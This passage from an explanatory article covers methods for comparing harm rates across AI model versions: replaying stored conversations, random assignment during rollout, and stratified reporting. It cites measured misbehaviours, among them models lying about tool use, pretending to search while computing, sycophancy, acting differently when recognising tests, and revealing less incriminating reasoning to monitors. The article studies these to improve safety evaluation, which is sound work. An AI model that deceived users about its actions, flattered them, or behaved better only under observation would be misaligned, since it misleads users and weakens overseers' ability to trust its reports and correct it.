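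Predicting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 might appear as 15 or 6.7. The individual results for GPT-5.4 varied widely:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in production | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
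| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Calculator hacking* means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Its actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming GPT-5.2's rates would continue (P = 0.66).

Williams and colleagues point out that the replay had a smaller error than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Looking only at these categories favours the replay, since assuming no change is bound to do badly where a large change occurred. A developer also doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

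Williams and colleagues also separated errors caused by the replay system from errors caused by the change of traffic. To measure the first, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic and compared the results with its production rates. To measure the second, they compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own traffic with its replies to GPT-5.2's traffic. Most of the largest errors came from the replay system, which did not generate replies in quite the same way as the live product. The change of traffic alone would have put the estimates off by a factor of at most about 2.5.

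That second comparison measures a case-mix effect almost directly, because the model and replay system stayed the same and only the conversations differed. A factor of 2.5 is large enough to reverse many comparisons between versions, though it comes from the most extreme of 20 categories and chance may have inflated it.

Both versions should therefore answer in the same replay system. Comparing GPT-5.4's replayed harassment rate with GPT-5.2's production rate would have suggested a fall of 35%. GPT-5.2's replayed rate was 37.6 per 100,000, so comparing the two replayed rates gives a fall of only 3%. The real rate rose by 13%, so this comparison still gets the direction wrong, but it is much closer.

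Another advantage of replay over test prompts is that models rarely recognise it as a test. When asked whether conversations came from real use or a test, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and nearly all of the conventional evaluations as tests. If one version recognises tests more often than another and behaves better when it does, test prompts could show an improvement that users never see.

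### Where replay fails

The user's messages in a stored conversation were written in reply to version 1, so they may not fit what version 2 says. If version 2 refuses a request that version 1 answered, the user's next recorded message may thank the model for help it did not give. The method therefore covers one reply at a time, and the earlier replies in each conversation still come from version 1. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. The limit of one reply may be a small problem for most conversations, but it rules out measuring retries or attacks that develop over many messages.

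Recorded attacks also favour the new version, because the people who wrote them were trying to get past the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer jailbreaks from a fixed set than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI says it expected this because the prompts were designed to break earlier models. Testers can make the comparison fairer by having the same attacker start afresh on each version, with the same number of attempts.

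A similar bias arises if the developer replays only the conversations in which version 1 failed. Suppose version 1 has a 10% chance of responding harmfully to each of 1,000 requests, and does so about 100 times. If the developer sends only those 100 requests to an identical copy of version 1, the copy will respond harmfully to about 10 and look 90% safer. A replay set for estimating harm rates should be a random sample, or one with known sampling probabilities that the analyst can correct for.

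To test Claude Opus 4.7 for sycophancy, Anthropic selected conversations that users had shared as feedback and in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, then had the new model continue them. On relationship advice, Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6. Anthropic calls this a stress test under deliberately adverse conditions, which is a sensible use for such a sample. But the rate may not halve in ordinary conversations, and if Opus 4.6 produced some of the original sycophantic responses, the selection would also have biased the comparison against it.

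Agents that use tools are harder to replay. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes two approaches. A mock replay gives the new model the tool outputs that the old model received. A live replay runs the task again on current systems, where the results may differ because the world has changed. Recorded outputs are of little use if the new model makes a call that the old one never made. In a live replay, an unreleased model could leak data or delete files.

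Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of these resources, the judge chose the simulation 11.6% of the time.

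OpenAI later compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to the system card, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. If both models worked on the same tasks, an easier mix of tasks can't explain the difference. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, as the graders for misaligned behaviour did in the ChatGPT study, part of the difference could come from behaviour it missed.

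Privacy limits which conversations a developer can store and replay. Williams and colleagues removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. These exclusions change the case mix, and a replay cannot detect a rise in harm among requests it leaves out. The developer should compare the case mix of the replay sample with that of all traffic, as far as privacy rules allow, and report which strata are missing.

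Outside researchers usually have no access to private conversations, as OpenAI notes on its alignment blog. Williams and colleagues therefore replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

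Finally, replay misses very rare harms. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Random assignment during rollout

While both versions are in service, the developer can assign users to one or the other at random, so that the two groups differ only by chance. Unlike replay, random assignment also captures what happens after the first reply, including follow-up questions, retries and attackers who change their approach.

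The developer should assign each user, rather than each conversation, to a version. If each new conversation could go to either version, someone version 2 refused could start again and reach version 1. Version 1 would then receive more of the persistent attackers and look riskier than it is. An attacker might still open several accounts and keep using whichever version was easier to break.

Random assignment balances the users but not the requests they send, since refusals can end conversations or provoke retries. Counting harms per assigned user avoids this problem, because the version cannot affect how many users the developer assigned to it. The analysis also has to treat each user's requests as related, because 28 harms from five people provide far less evidence than 28 harms from 28 people.

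The average can still hide a stratum that got worse. Suppose reviewers grade 100,000 current responses from each version, all from different users. They would expect these results:

| | Version 1 harms | Version 2 harms | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 12 | 2.00 | 0.75 to 5.3 |
| L | 40 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.71 |
| All | 46 | 28 | 0.61 | 0.38 to 0.97 |

A developer who looked only at the last row would conclude that version 2 was safer, which is true for current traffic, but would miss that the measured English rate had doubled. The interval for English includes 1, so the increase could be due to chance. Reviewers would have to grade more English responses to find out.

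Random assignment also exposes real people to whichever version is worse. Starting with a small share of users limits the damage, but the comparison then takes longer because harms accumulate slowly. Replay should come first, since it can reveal a serious problem before anyone outside the company uses the new version.

### A decision sequence and a reporting statement

These comparisons work best in combination. For a new release, a developer could proceed as follows:

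1. Write down the decision and the traffic it concerns, then choose the reference mix.
2. Check that labels and graders work the same way for both versions.
3. If both versions can still run, replay a random sample of recent requests on both. Otherwise, compare audited responses from the two periods.
4. Look at the change in each stratum, with its interval. If every rate moved the same way, give one standardised ratio and name the mix. If some rose and others fell, add the break-even share and compare it with the range of traffic expected.
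5. If a stratum has too few harms, grade more of its responses. Merge strata or use predicted risk only for factors whose effects seem stable.
6. During the rollout, assign users at random and check whether the live results agree with the replay. If they disagree, look for retries, new kinds of attack or a fault in the replay system.

The statement below applies this to the chatbot with English and L. It assumes that version 1 is no longer available, so the figures come from audits of 1,000,000 responses per version in the two periods. Rates are harms per 10,000 responses, with 95% intervals in brackets.

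The raw harm rate rose from 1.9 for version 1 to 2.8 for version 2, while requests in language L grew from 10% to 40% of traffic. The rate in English rose from 1.0 to 2.0, a ratio of 2.0 (1.5 to 2.6), and the rate in L fell from 10.0 to 4.0, a ratio of 0.40 (0.31 to 0.51). Standardised to current traffic (60% English, 40% L), the overall rates are 4.6 for version 1 and 2.8 for version 2, a ratio of 0.61 (0.49 to 0.75). Standardised to the earlier traffic (90% English, 10% L), they are 1.9 and 2.2, a ratio of 1.16 (0.94 to 1.42). Version 2 has the lower overall rate when L makes up more than about 14% of requests (9% to 22%).
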